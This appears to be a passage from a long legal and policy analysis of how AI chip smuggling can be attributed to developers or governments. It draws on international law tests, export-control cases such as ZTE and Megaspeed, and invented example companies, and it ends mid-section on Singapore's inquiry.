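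The ICJ rejected the looser "overall control" test for state responsibility in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. Antonio Cassese, one of the judges in the Tadić appeal, discusses the reasoning in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*. The court thought the test might be suitable for deciding whether an armed conflict was international, but saw no logical reason to use it to decide whether a state was responsible for what an armed group did. One dissenting opinion (International Court of Justice, 2007) argued that overall control was the better test when the state and the group shared the aim of committing international crimes. That argument would not help much in a chip case, because smuggling servers is not an international crime in this sense.

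Three versions of the Lantern case show how the tests differ:

- A ministry pays for 40 per cent of Lantern's cluster and wants the company to catch up with its American rivals. This fails both tests, because it amounts to funding and a shared aim.
- A ministry official also chairs a monthly meeting that approves Lantern's research and hardware plans, but never discusses suppliers. This arguably satisfies the overall control test. It fails the effective control test, because the official did not control the purchase.
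- The official tells Lantern's purchasing manager to place the order with Harbour. The instruction is enough to make the purchase China's act, and nobody needs to measure the ministry's general control over the company.

The second version is probably the hardest to judge, because governments supervise strategic industries in many ordinary ways. Under the looser test, much of what a closely supervised company did could count as the state's act, including things the state never considered. Effective control is the better test for chip purchases, both because it avoids this problem and because the ICJ has upheld it. But neither court was considering corporate procurement, so applying either test to a developer involves some guesswork.

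### Is breaking American export law an international wrong?

A state is responsible under international law only if an act is attributable to it and breaches an international obligation it owes. American export regulations are domestic law, and China has no general duty to obey them or to enforce them on its own companies. Even if a unit of the Chinese army bought smuggled H100s, the purchase alone would probably not be an international wrong, although the broker could go to prison in the United States.

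Other facts could change this. Diplomats have a treaty duty to respect the laws of the country where they serve, so a consul who smuggled chips out of California would put China in breach. Chinese agents who ran a covert purchasing operation on American soil might violate US sovereignty. UN Security Council sanctions ban the supply of industrial machinery and electrical equipment to North Korea, so a government that sold it AI servers would break an international obligation.

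This limits the use of countermeasures, which are normally unlawful steps that a state may take to make another state stop a wrong or repair the harm. Eichensehr, in *Cyberattack Attribution as Empowerment and Constraint*, explains that a state may take them only against the state responsible for the wrong. They are not allowed if there was no international wrong. A government that gets either judgement wrong may itself be breaking the law.

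The United States rarely needs countermeasures in chip cases because it can refuse licences, put companies on the Entity List, prosecute brokers or cancel official visits. Lawyers call unfriendly but lawful measures like these "retorsion", and a state can use them without showing a previous wrong. China disputes that the chip controls are lawful and complained about them to the World Trade Organization in December 2022, but that dispute is about trade rules and their security exception and does not depend on who bought the chips.

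Suppose instead that American hackers disabled the servers in Inner Mongolia. Many states would say this violated Chinese sovereignty. To justify it as a countermeasure, Washington would have to show that China was responsible for the purchase and that the purchase breached an obligation China owed to the United States. The breach would be difficult to show even with a signed order from a minister. Proof of state involvement is therefore more useful for diplomacy and for deciding which companies to restrict than for legally justifying retaliation.

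### What cyberattack investigators have learned

Governments have much more experience of accusing one another of hacking than of chip smuggling. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides an investigation into three levels. The tactical level covers how the intruders got in, the operational level covers the structure of the attack and the profile of the attacker, and the strategic level covers who was responsible, why they did it and how to respond. Uncertainty tends to grow from the first level to the third, because investigators can settle a narrow technical question with physical or digital traces but have to infer a motive. The levels do not have to come in that order, since an informant may name a government before anyone has examined a computer.

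In a chip case, the tactical questions are which chips moved and by what route. The operational questions are who organised the front companies and who paid the brokers, and the strategic question is whether a developer or a government was behind them. Rid and Buchanan warn that a lot of technical detail doesn't necessarily make the strategic answer more certain. For example, the Blackwell fingerprint that Will DePue found in DeepSeek's V4 is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but a stronger match would be no better as evidence that a ministry had ordered the chips.

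According to *Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution*, the most advanced states no longer find it difficult to identify the machines used in an intrusion, but they still struggle to establish who is legally responsible, partly because of deception and partly because the legal rules are vague. States can also hide their role by delegating the work to outside agents. *Honing Cyber Attribution* suggests assessing how inclined a state is to do this, partly to correct false positives from technical methods.

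Inferring a state sponsor from the choice of target would work less well for chips than for hacking. A hacking group that spends months inside a foreign defence ministry's networks has few obvious ways to profit unless a government is paying, so its choice of target is some evidence of a sponsor. An AI developer wants chips for its own business and would try to buy them whether or not officials had asked it to, so the purchase itself is very weak evidence that a state ordered it.

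### Must a government publish its evidence?

In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN agreed that accusations of wrongful acts against states "should be substantiated", in the part of their report on how international law applies to cyberspace. The statement does not specify how much evidence a government should produce or whether the public should see it.

The United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands deny that they have any legal duty to publish evidence for their accusations. Eichensehr (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, reports that Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, called disclosure a "policy choice", and that Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, took the same view. Customary law develops when states consistently follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Governments now often publish some evidence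 with their accusations, but by insisting that they do so voluntarily, they prevent the practice from becoming customary law.

Eichensehr accepts that no such duty exists yet, at least for attacks less serious than an armed attack. She wants states to create one, so that a government that publicly accused another would have to give enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate the claim. Governments could still choose not to make an accusation. She argues that if giving evidence is voluntary, a government can stop whenever it finds the practice inconvenient, and that an accused state can't rebut an accusation that contains no evidence. Unsupported claims also tend to persuade only allies. When several governments blamed Russia in 2020 for cyberattacks on Georgia, the Czech foreign ministry said that it lacked the primary forensic evidence but had no reason to doubt its allies.

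The main objection to a duty to publish evidence is that publication can expose an informant or a method of surveillance. *Understanding transnational attribution* notes that states often rely on intelligence they are unwilling to share, which leaves lasting questions about how they reached their findings. Eichensehr replies that several detailed American accusations, including indictments, protected such secrets, and that governments can cite evidence from private researchers instead. When the FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, it gave little evidence, and prominent security experts doubted the claim. The FBI then disclosed that the hackers had mistakenly revealed internet addresses that only North Korea used. This supports her argument, since the FBI could evidently release more than it first did. But a duty to publish would still expose some secrets, and it would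 sometimes prevent states from making true accusations.

Her proposal suits chip cases fairly well. The United States needs Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to investigate companies on their own territory, and they have less reason than a close ally to accept an accusation on trust. The American official's unsupported claim in February 2026 about DeepSeek's Blackwells would not have met her test at the time, though the test covers accusations against states and the official accused a company. DePue's study later let outsiders check the type of chip, but the official offered no public evidence of any order from the Chinese government.

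### The evidence on China

The best public evidence of purchases by the Chinese state comes from its own tenders. Reuters reviewed tender documents in January 2024 and found that military bodies, state-run research institutes and universities had bought small quantities of restricted Nvidia chips. One army unit in Wuxi sought three A100s in October 2023 and one H100 the following January. If the unit bought them, the purchase was an act of a state organ. But a tender shows only what a buyer wanted, and Reuters could not find out who had won these contracts. A supplier might also have filled a small order from stock imported before the controls. The New York Times report mentioned earlier, on units that work on nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, is also about what the military sought.

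American politicians make a broader claim about private developers. A letter to the Commerce Secretary from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) described DeepSeek as "integrated into People's Liberation Army (PLA) systems". Its main source was a report by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, and that report cited military procurement records. According to the letter, military hospitals and defence mobilisation planners had reportedly begun to use DeepSeek's models, and police forces were building them into surveillance systems.

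These records may well be accurate, but they do not connect the state with DeepSeek's chips. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so the army could use them without the company's help or knowledge. Even a contract between the army and DeepSeek would show only that the state benefited from DeepSeek's work, which is the fifth relation in the table. Article 11 would require much more. The committee also acknowledged that nothing in the public record identified DeepSeek as a military contractor when Nvidia was giving it technical support. Its letter includes no reply from DeepSeek.

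The committee also argues that Chinese law compels every organisation to cooperate with state intelligence, and that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" removes the line between civilian and military work. Both would make it easier for officials to give DeepSeek an order, but they are not evidence that officials gave one, and Article 8 requires a link to the particular purchase. If a general legal duty to cooperate were enough, every act of every Chinese company would be attributable to China.

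Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told Axios that Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek "work for the Chinese military". Axios did not report what evidence he had. Alibaba had rejected a similar allegation in November 2025, and Tencent had said in January 2025 that it was neither a military company nor a military supplier. In the same Axios article, Leland Miller of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, inferred from the Super Micro case that China's technology industry was desperate for advanced chips. His inference is more reasonable, but such desperation is evidence of commercial demand at least as much as of state direction.

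Beijing has mostly responded to such claims in general terms. Its embassy did not address the facts when it replied to the February allegation about DeepSeek. The foreign ministry said in 2025 that the government had never required companies to collect or store data illegally. That statement addresses part of the committee's argument about intelligence, but not the question of chips.

China's policy on Nvidia's products is more informative than its statements. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the country's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The next month the newspaper reported that customs officers were inspecting chip shipments at major ports. They had first checked products that Nvidia made for China, then extended the checks to advanced chips smuggled in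 breach of American controls. In January 2026 Reuters reported that customs officials had told agents that the H200 was not allowed into the country, and that the government had told companies to buy it only when necessary.

These reports rely on unnamed sources, but they are hard to reconcile with a national policy of ordering private companies to buy smuggled Nvidia chips. Beijing seems to have wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips instead. Officials could still have made exceptions for a favoured developer, which the phrase "only when necessary" would allow. They could also have ignored purchases they disliked, since reselling controlled chips inside China remained legal. The public evidence is more consistent with officials tolerating the purchases than ordering them, although a secret order would leave little public trace.

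The same policy would be a poor defence if the buyer were the army. Beijing could argue that a private developer had ignored its guidance and acted alone, but under Article 7 a military unit that bought smuggled chips against orders would still have acted for China.

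## Can a standard that requires a link to senior decision-makers work?

Under a senior-link standard, investigators could attribute an acquisition to a developer or a state only if evidence connected it to the developer's or state's senior decision-makers. This would be stricter than the Entity List test and the international law on state responsibility, neither of which requires proof that senior decision-makers knew about a purchase.

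No law or published proposal appears to require a link to senior decision-makers before AI compute can be attributed. The closest is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how governments could check compliance with international rules on AI. It lists as an open question how to tell whether a company's violation has government backing, and suggests that reporting duties might help. Investigators in other fields have more experience looking for such links, in export cases against Chinese companies and in inquiries into what heads of state had ordered.

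### Five kinds of link

| Link, strongest first | What the evidence must show | Example from the Lantern case |
|---|---|---|
| Written order | A leader told staff to make the purchase | The chief executive writes: "Get the H100s from Harbour" |
| Approval | Staff proposed the purchase and a leader agreed | The chief executive signs a plan that names Harbour and the chips |
| Actual knowledge | A leader learned of the purchase and let it continue | The purchasing manager briefs the chief executive, who does nothing |
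| Deliberate avoidance | A leader saw warning signs and chose not to ask | The chief executive tells staff to leave suppliers out of their reports |
| Failure to prevent | Staff made the purchase and the company had no reasonable checks | Nobody at Lantern asks where rented servers come from |

A strict version of the standard would accept only an order, approval or actual knowledge. A broad version would also accept deliberate avoidance, which American export law already treats as a kind of knowledge. Hughes Hubbard point out that awareness of a high probability can change as new information arrives. A chief executive who innocently approved a purchase in March could therefore "know" about the violation by June if a warning letter arrived in May. Failure to prevent requires no evidence about what any leader thought, so a standard that accepted it would hardly require a link to senior decision-makers.

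What the leader approved also matters. Lantern's chief executive signed a budget line for "domestic compute," which shows approval of spending but not of smuggling. If investigators treated the two as equivalent, they could meet the standard in nearly every case, because someone senior approves every large budget.

### What ZTE's leaders signed

The best-documented company case is ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In March 2017 it admitted 380 violations of American export rules, including shipping American-made equipment to Iran and North Korea. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation and ZTE Kangxun Telecommunications Ltd* describes a report that ZTE's chief executive and three other executives signed in late summer 2011. The report listed large fines, prison for senior managers and a place on the American "Blacklist"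 as risks, and set out a plan for managing them while the Iranian projects continued. It assigned roles to more than 70 employees from over 20 departments.

The signatures showed that ZTE's top executives knew what American law required and had approved a plan for carrying on, so investigators did not have to infer this from the company's organisation chart. The evidence about a later decision is slightly weaker. ZTE suspended shipments to Iran in 2012, and its lawyers opposed resuming them in 2013. That November the chief executive chaired a meeting of senior managers, after which ZTE planned to resume the shipments through another Chinese company. The charges do not quote an instruction from him, so his approval has to be inferred from his chairing the meeting, though that inference is fairly safe. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, ZTE's plea agreement alleged that "the highest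 levels of management" had approved the scheme.

ZTE needed all this paperwork because it was building telephone networks across Iran, which took hundreds of millions of dollars and many people. Buying 800 chips through a broker takes far fewer people, who could agree on the purchase in person without paperwork. ZTE also became more careful. By 2014 it was leaving the names of Iranian customers out of its sales system, and in early 2016 a team of 13 employees deleted records of the shipments while the company automatically erased the team's emails every day. A developer planning to smuggle chips can read about ZTE's mistakes in the published charges.

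The settlement would have been less useful for establishing a link to the Chinese state. ZTE promised to give BIS the information it requested, except for Chinese state secrets. If ZTE withheld documents on that ground, it only had to say how many there were, describe them and confirm that it had asked the authorities for permission to release them. According to the charges, ZTE's chief executive stressed the company's government connections when speaking to an Iranian customer and offered help with finance from Chinese banks. This sales pitch does not show that any official directed the evasion.

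### Huawei's finance chief

Evidence may also link an executive to the concealment of a deal rather than to the deal itself. In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, at the request of the United States. US prosecutors accused her of misleading the bank HSBC about Huawei's control of Skycom, a company that did business in Iran. A slide presentation she gave to a banker in 2013 was important evidence. In September 2021 she admitted in an agreed statement of facts that she had misdescribed the relationship. In return prosecutors deferred the charges, and the court dismissed them the following year. She did not plead guilty, and Huawei denies the charges against it.

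The slides tied a named executive to a false account of the Iranian business, but they did not show that she ordered any shipment. The case is encouraging for investigators because they could use the bank's own record of what she said and did not need Huawei's files. A chip developer's leaders may likewise have to explain large purchases to banks, investors or auditors.

### How far up must the link go?

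Under American law, a company can be convicted without evidence linking its senior decision-makers to the crime. Since a 1909 Supreme Court decision on illegal railway rebates, companies have been criminally liable for what employees do within the scope of their jobs, if the employees act at least partly for the company's benefit. Lantern's purchasing manager would be senior enough. Under Justice Department guidance, however, prosecutors should consider management's role when deciding whether to charge the company.

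For decades Britain had something close to a strict senior-link standard, which it has now relaxed twice. For most offences that required a guilty state of mind, prosecutors could convict a company only if the offender represented its "directing mind and will". In 1971 the House of Lords decided that a Tesco store manager did not meet this test, because he was too junior in a chain with hundreds of shops. The rule made small firms easier to convict than large ones, since the owner of a small firm usually makes the decisions personally.

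A test based on the conduct of a "senior manager" came into force for economic crimes on 26 December 2023, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended it to every criminal offence. The law firm Reed Smith gives the extension's start date as 29 June 2026 and says the manager must have been acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes the definition of a senior manager as wide. It covers people who play a significant role in deciding how to manage the organisation's activities, or in managing them.

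Under this test, the head of infrastructure at an AI developer would probably count as a senior manager, because computing is a large part of the business. Lantern's purchasing manager might not, if he only placed orders that others had planned. The British reform suggests that a senior-link standard is easier to defend if "senior" includes the people who run a major department. But the test has applied to all offences for only a few months, so there is little evidence of how courts will apply it in export cases.

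### What investigators established about heads of state

Companies keep accounts that can serve as evidence, but investigators who want to connect a state's leaders to an act often have to rely on intercepted calls and on what they know about how the government makes decisions.

In July 2014 a Russian Buk missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. International investigators reported in February 2023 that there were "strong indications" that President Vladimir Putin had decided to supply the missile system to separatists. According to the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *JIT MH17* (2023), Russian officials said in recorded calls that the president decided on military support, and that one had to wait because the only person who could make the decision was at a summit in France, where Putin was at the time. The investigators also had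 concrete information that the separatists' request for heavier air defence reached Putin and was granted. They did not know whether the request mentioned a Buk, so they inferred that part from the weapons that arrived soon afterwards. Russia denies supplying the missile system.

Prosecutors decided this evidence fell short of the high bar for a criminal conviction, and Putin had immunity as head of state anyway. One said the findings could still be important in proceedings about Russia's liability as a state. This is a problem for the strict standard because a state can be responsible for an act even when nobody can prove what its president knew.

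The investigators also found that the separatists' prime minister and a general in Russia's security service were in contact more than twenty times on the day of the attack, but could not establish that either man knew in advance that a Buk was available. A record of twenty calls between Lantern's chief executive and its purchasing manager would be equally weak evidence that they had discussed Harbour.

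The American assessment of the killing of Jamal Khashoggi relied much more on structure. Saudi agents killed Khashoggi, a journalist critical of the Saudi government, in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul in October 2018. ODNI's *Assessing the Saudi Government's Role in the Killing of Jamal Khashoggi* (2021) concluded that Crown Prince Muhammad bin Salman had approved an operation to "capture or kill" him. It based this mainly on the prince's control of decision-making in the kingdom, the involvement of a close adviser and seven men from a guard unit that answered only to the prince, and his support for using violence against dissidents abroad. The released text cites no order from him, though the intelligence behind it may have been more specific.

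Saudi Arabia initially denied knowing what had happened to Khashoggi. According to CBS News' *CIA concludes Saudi crown prince ordered Jamal Khashoggi's assassination*, it then called the killing a rogue operation and denied that the prince was involved. The evidence about the guard unit makes that account hard to believe, because the unit's members had an unusually direct connection to the prince. A developer's purchasing staff would rarely have such a close tie to the chief executive.

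Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, have gone furthest in tracing a chain of command, but it took years. In their first report on who was responsible for attacks in Syria, they found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin twice and chlorine once on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017 (OPCW, 2020). They reasoned that attacks of such a strategic nature happen only on orders from the highest levels of the armed forces, but they could not establish the specific chain of command. Syria had refused them access to the sites and to people in the country. The team's coordinator said in remarks published with the report that the inspectors had considered whether "rogue" units were responsible and had found nothing to support the idea (OPCW, 2020). Syria called the report misleading,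 according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Investigation Confirms Syria Responsible for Three Chemical Attacks in 2017*.

After President Bashar al-Assad fled Syria in December 2024, the new authorities gave the inspectors full access and original documents. The OPCW (2026) report on a chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita in October 2016 described information that the army's General Command, under Assad's authority, had delegated the power to use chlorine to operational commanders. This supports the earlier judgement that the leadership was responsible, but it also shows that leaders can authorise a kind of attack without ordering each one. If Lantern's chief executive had told staff to get chips from anyone who would sell them, investigators might never find an order that named Harbour.

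### When is an organisation chart good evidence?

These cases suggest that an organisation's structure can support a link to senior decision-makers if subordinates would have been very unlikely to act without approval. Suppose an analyst has no written order and begins with even odds that a leader approved a purchase. If the organisation's structure makes such a purchase 20 times as likely with the leader's approval as without it, the odds become 20 to 1, or a probability of about 95 per cent. If the purchase is only twice as likely with approval, the odds become 2 to 1, or about 67 per cent.

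The ratio would probably be high for a founder who personally signs every large payment, and low for a conglomerate whose divisions buy their own servers. An investigator therefore needs to know how the particular company makes purchases, and general statements about Chinese business or politics are a poor substitute. Even a high ratio only makes it likely that the leader approved the purchase, and the leader might have thought the chips were licensed.

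### The case for the standard

One reason to require a link to senior decision-makers is fairness. A large developer may employ thousands of people, most of whom have nothing to do with buying chips. If BIS lists the company because of one manager's purchase, the other employees also lose access to American technology. Evidence that senior decision-makers were involved gives some assurance that the company itself was responsible.

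The standard would also prevent some mistaken escalations. In the Lantern case, Washington could not accuse Beijing until it had evidence that someone with authority over policy had approved the purchase.

The standard would also help governments choose a useful response. If a developer's leaders had adopted smuggling as a policy, they would probably respond to the arrest of one broker by hiring another. A private warning to headquarters might be enough to stop smuggling by a regional manager who had acted alone.

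But investigators can't rely on a company's claim that the culprit acted alone, since almost any organisation accused of wrongdoing can make it. ZTE told BIS that it had disciplined the employees involved in its Iranian business. In April 2018 BIS cut the company off from American goods after finding that it had made false statements about this and paid many of those employees their full bonuses.

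### Objections and replies

Under a strict standard, leaders would gain by staying uninformed. Suppose that being listed would cost a developer $200 million, and that investigators have a 40 per cent chance of proving that it used smuggled chips. If its leaders discuss the purchase in writing, investigators also have a 50 per cent chance of proving that they knew. If the leaders tell staff to keep them out of it, that chance falls to 5 per cent. The expected losses are:

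- Informed leaders: 0.4 × 0.5 × $200 million = $40 million
- Uninformed leaders: 0.4 × 0.05 × $200 million = $4 million

The company saves $36 million because its leaders stopped asking questions. If proof of use were enough to list the company, its expected loss would be $80 million whether or not its leaders asked questions.

Supporters of the standard could adopt the broad version, which counts deliberate avoidance. If this raised the chance of proof from 5 to 25 per cent, the expected loss for uninformed leaders would rise to $20 million and the saving would fall to $20 million. The incentive to stay uninformed would be weaker but still large. Deliberate avoidance is also hard to distinguish from ordinary delegation, because the head of a large company has good reasons not to read every invoice.

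A second problem is that most of the proof would be in China, whose government is unlikely to help. After eight and a half years, the MH17 investigators similarly said that any further evidence would have to come from Russia or from Russian insiders. The Super Micro indictment does allege direction by senior leaders, as the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) notes, but those leaders worked for an American seller.

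Some of the evidence may be elsewhere. BIS served a subpoena on ZTE's American subsidiary, and HSBC had its own record of Meng's presentation. Developers with foreign subsidiaries, investors or bank accounts will leave similar traces, but they can avoid many of them by paying a domestic reseller in yuan. A strict standard would therefore work best against the companies most open to foreign scrutiny, and would penalize them for that openness.

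Evidence of a senior link also tends to arrive late. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2017), investigators pursued ZTE for five years, and BIS put it on the Entity List in March 2016 mainly because of two internal documents. ZTE executives had signed one of them four and a half years earlier. The Kafr Zeita findings took more than nine years. Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* reports that Syria's new government has handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, but it took a change of government to get them. DeepSeek released V4 sixteen months after V3. At that pace, a developer could release three more models in the time between the ZTE signatures and the Entity List decision.

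Defenders of the standard usually answer that governments can act against brokers and restrict further sales while they look for evidence about senior decision-makers. This is a good answer, but it gives up part of the standard. If BIS may list a developer solely on evidence that it used the compute, BIS has already attributed the acquisition to the developer without a link to senior decision-makers.

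The standard also carries a political risk, because a government that doesn't want to act can always ask for more evidence. During his first term, Donald Trump and his advisers questioned the finding on Khashoggi because there was no "smoking gun", and said that the relationship with Saudi Arabia was too important, according to Good Morning America. Axios' *U.S. releases report finding Saudi prince approved Khashoggi operation* (2021) reports that his administration kept the assessment from the public for over a year. Defenders of the standard could reduce this risk by specifying in advance which kinds of evidence would be enough, although officials would still have to judge whether the evidence was reliable.

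Finally, the standard would give foreign developers more protection than American companies have at home. American agencies punished Cadence without quoting any incriminating message from its top executives, so it would be strange to require one before restricting sales to a developer in Hangzhou. Cadence could have defended itself in court, whereas a foreign company on the Entity List can only write to a committee, but that difference is mainly a reason to improve the procedure for removing companies from the list.

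### Three invented developers

Heron has 60 employees. In 2025 it spends $68 million on 2,000 smuggled H100s, about three-quarters of its spending for the year. Bank records show that the founder signed every payment to the broker, and he said in a public talk that he chose the H100 himself. No message shows that he knew the chips were smuggled, but an AI founder in China in 2025 would almost certainly have known that H100s needed a licence. Investigators could probably meet even the strict standard without help from China.

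Suppose Millstone, a conglomerate with 90,000 employees, has a computing budget of $4 billion. One of its regional managers buys 800 smuggled H100s for $27 million, or 0.7 per cent of the budget, and tells colleagues to keep it from headquarters. The purchase has no senior link under either version of the standard, unless "senior" includes regional managers. That seems the right result if the question is whether Millstone has a policy of smuggling. But Millstone still has the chips, and if headquarters keeps using them after learning where they came from, that decision would establish the senior link.

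Saltmarsh buys 12,000 smuggled H100s for about $400 million. When a compliance officer asks about the suppliers, the board tells the infrastructure department to stop naming suppliers in its reports. Investigators prove in 2025 that Saltmarsh is using the chips, but they learn about the board's instruction only in 2029, when the compliance officer emigrates with a copy of the minutes. This evidence would meet the broad version of the standard four years after investigators proved the chip use, but it would never meet the strict version, because the minutes do not show that the board knew the answer to the officer's question.

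The strict standard therefore catches Heron but misses Saltmarsh, which bought six times as many chips. British lawyers made a similar complaint about the "directing mind" rule.

### Alternatives to a general requirement

Governments could require evidence linking senior decision-makers to a purchase only for the most serious responses, such as prosecuting an executive or publicly accusing a state of directing the purchase. The requirement would change little for prosecutions, which already require proof of intent, but would be more useful for public accusations. State organs should be an exception. If an army unit buys smuggled chips, a government should be free to say so without evidence that a general or a minister was involved, provided it doesn't claim that they gave the order.

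Another option is to presume that leaders knew about any purchase above a certain number of chips, and let the developer rebut this. At the $34,000 per chip paid in the Houston case, 10,000 H100s would cost $340 million, and very few companies spend that much without asking their leaders. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, uses a threshold to mark the amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible, so that everything above it needs checking. The study covers only technical feasibility and does not address whether a threshold could also support a legal presumption about what leaders knew.

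A fixed threshold would be easy to apply but would miss small companies such as Heron. A second threshold, based on the purchase's share of the developer's computing budget, could catch them. A developer could split a purchase into smaller orders, so the rule would have to count them together. Rebutting the presumption is a harder problem, because an innocent chief executive would have to show that he or she did not know something, and Chinese secrecy law might prevent the company from releasing the records that would help. The presumption would therefore be easier to defend as a basis for restricting sales than for imposing penalties.

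A duty to account for compute would avoid the need to prove what anyone knew or intended. A developer would have to document where it got the chips for a large training run, with serial numbers or rental contracts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly suggests that cloud companies and host governments could reasonably be expected to notice violations sooner than an international inspector would, and to report them. Failure to report might count against them. The United States could require developers to keep such records as a condition of buying American chips or renting them abroad, but a developer that wanted neither could ignore the duty. Developers would also worry that the records revealed commercial secrets, and dishonest developers could forge them.

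The last alternative is liability for failing to prevent the purchase. Britain does this for bribery and, since September 2025, for fraud by people acting for large organisations. The organisation is liable unless it had adequate or reasonable procedures to prevent the offence. A similar rule for chips would give leaders a reason to ask about suppliers, because the organisation could not plead ignorance and would need good checks as its defence. The OPCW's coordinator made a similar point about Syrian commanders in 2020: "Even if authority can be delegated, responsibility cannot," as quoted in The Times of Israel's *In first, watchdog says Syria responsible for 2017 chemical attacks*. But the British offences depend on courts that can examine a company's procedures. BIS would struggle to do that in Hangzhou, and might take a well-written compliance manual as proof that a company's checks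 work.

The table shows when investigators could hold each invented developer responsible under the different rules, assuming the duty to account applied to all three.

| Rule | Heron | Millstone | Saltmarsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict senior link | 2025 | Never | Never |
| Broad senior link | 2025 | Never | 2029 |
| Senior link for the gravest responses only | 2025 | 2025, but no accusation against its leaders | 2025, with an accusation against its leaders possible in 2029 |
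| Presumption above 10,000 chips | 2025, but only because of the other evidence | No presumption | 2025, unless Saltmarsh rebuts it |
| Duty to account for compute | 2025 | 2025, unless headquarters finds and reports the chips | 2025 |
| Failure to prevent | 2025 | 2025, if its checks were poor | 2025 |

The most workable arrangement is probably to require a link to senior decision-makers only for accusations against leaders and claims that a state directed a purchase. Decisions about who may buy or rent more chips would instead depend on a company's duty to account for its chips. Saltmarsh could then lose access to American technology in 2025, but its board would not face a public accusation until someone had evidence of what the board did. Millstone would have a strong reason to find the 800 chips and report its own manager. A failure-to-prevent rule would give Millstone a similar reason,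 but would be harder to enforce against a company whose procedures American officials cannot inspect.

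## What does intelligence sharing add to the evidence?

Evidence about a smuggled server is spread across every country it passes through. In the Lantern case, the server maker's sales records are in the United States, the export declaration is in Malaysia and the servers are in Inner Mongolia. No government can order everyone along that route to hand over their records, so each depends on what the others choose to share.

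The clearest public example is Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company that BIS put on the Entity List in November 2026. American and Singaporean officials both investigated it, and Singapore has complained publicly about how little the Americans shared.

### Two inquiries into Megaspeed

According to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Megaspeed emerged in 2023, when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, set up an offshore unit in Singapore. Megaspeed rents out Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres, and its customers have reportedly included Alibaba. Its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026, according to trade records cited by Chakraborty in The Indian Express. Most lawyers at the time considered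 renting to Alibaba lawful, so large purchases were not evidence of an offence. Investigators were asking whether all the chips had stayed in South-East Asia.

In late 2024, US investigators reportedly found unopened boxes of new Nvidia chips at a Speedmatrix site. A smuggler might leave chips boxed in order to ship them on, but a legitimate company might also leave them boxed because its data centre was not ready.

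The American dates below come mainly from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, which The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises. Most Singaporean dates come from a Ministry of Home Affairs statement, which The Straits Times reported in *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*.

| Date | United States | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
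| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation; investigators reportedly visit Speedmatrix late in the year | |
| February 2025 | | Police and customs open an inquiry into several companies, including Megaspeed |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed | |
| 24 June 2025 | BIS checks Megaspeed and interviews its chief executive, Alice Huang | Police interview her the same day and impound her passport |
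| July 2025 | Officials meet their Singaporean counterparts | Police ask for help in getting Super Micro to cooperate |
| 26 February 2026 | | Police, having found insufficient evidence against her, return her passport |
| 12 November 2026 | | The ministry says that it has received limited help |
| 16 November 2026 | Commerce and Justice publish their timeline | |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS lists Megaspeed and six other companies | |
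| 24 November 2026 | | The prime minister says that the inquiry continues |

The US departments described Singaporean officers as partners in the June check, but the Singaporean ministry said it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed through that check. Both accounts could be true if BIS gave very short notice. Either way, Singapore had spent about four months investigating the company without knowing that the Americans were investigating it too.

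In February 2026, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, Singapore's police decided they could not show that Alice Huang had made false declarations about server purchases. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company and barred her from returning. Her directorship had formally ended in November 2023, but both governments described her as chief executive in 2025. The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* reports that Lawrence Wong, the prime minister, later said there had been "no basis for further prosecution".

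The declarations may have been false even though the evidence was found insufficient. But if better evidence arrives now, the police will struggle to use it against her, because she left Singapore on the day she got her passport back. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* relays a Bloomberg report that she is in China. None of the six other people under investigation has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

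Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it complies with US export controls, that Alice Huang left on 30 August 2025, and that it has hired an American law firm to count its chips. Nvidia has said its own checks found no Chinese shareholders in Megaspeed and no evidence of diversion.

### What Singapore asked for

Singapore prosecutes false statements, although it does not enforce American export controls. To prove that someone lied about where servers were going, it has to find out where the servers went.

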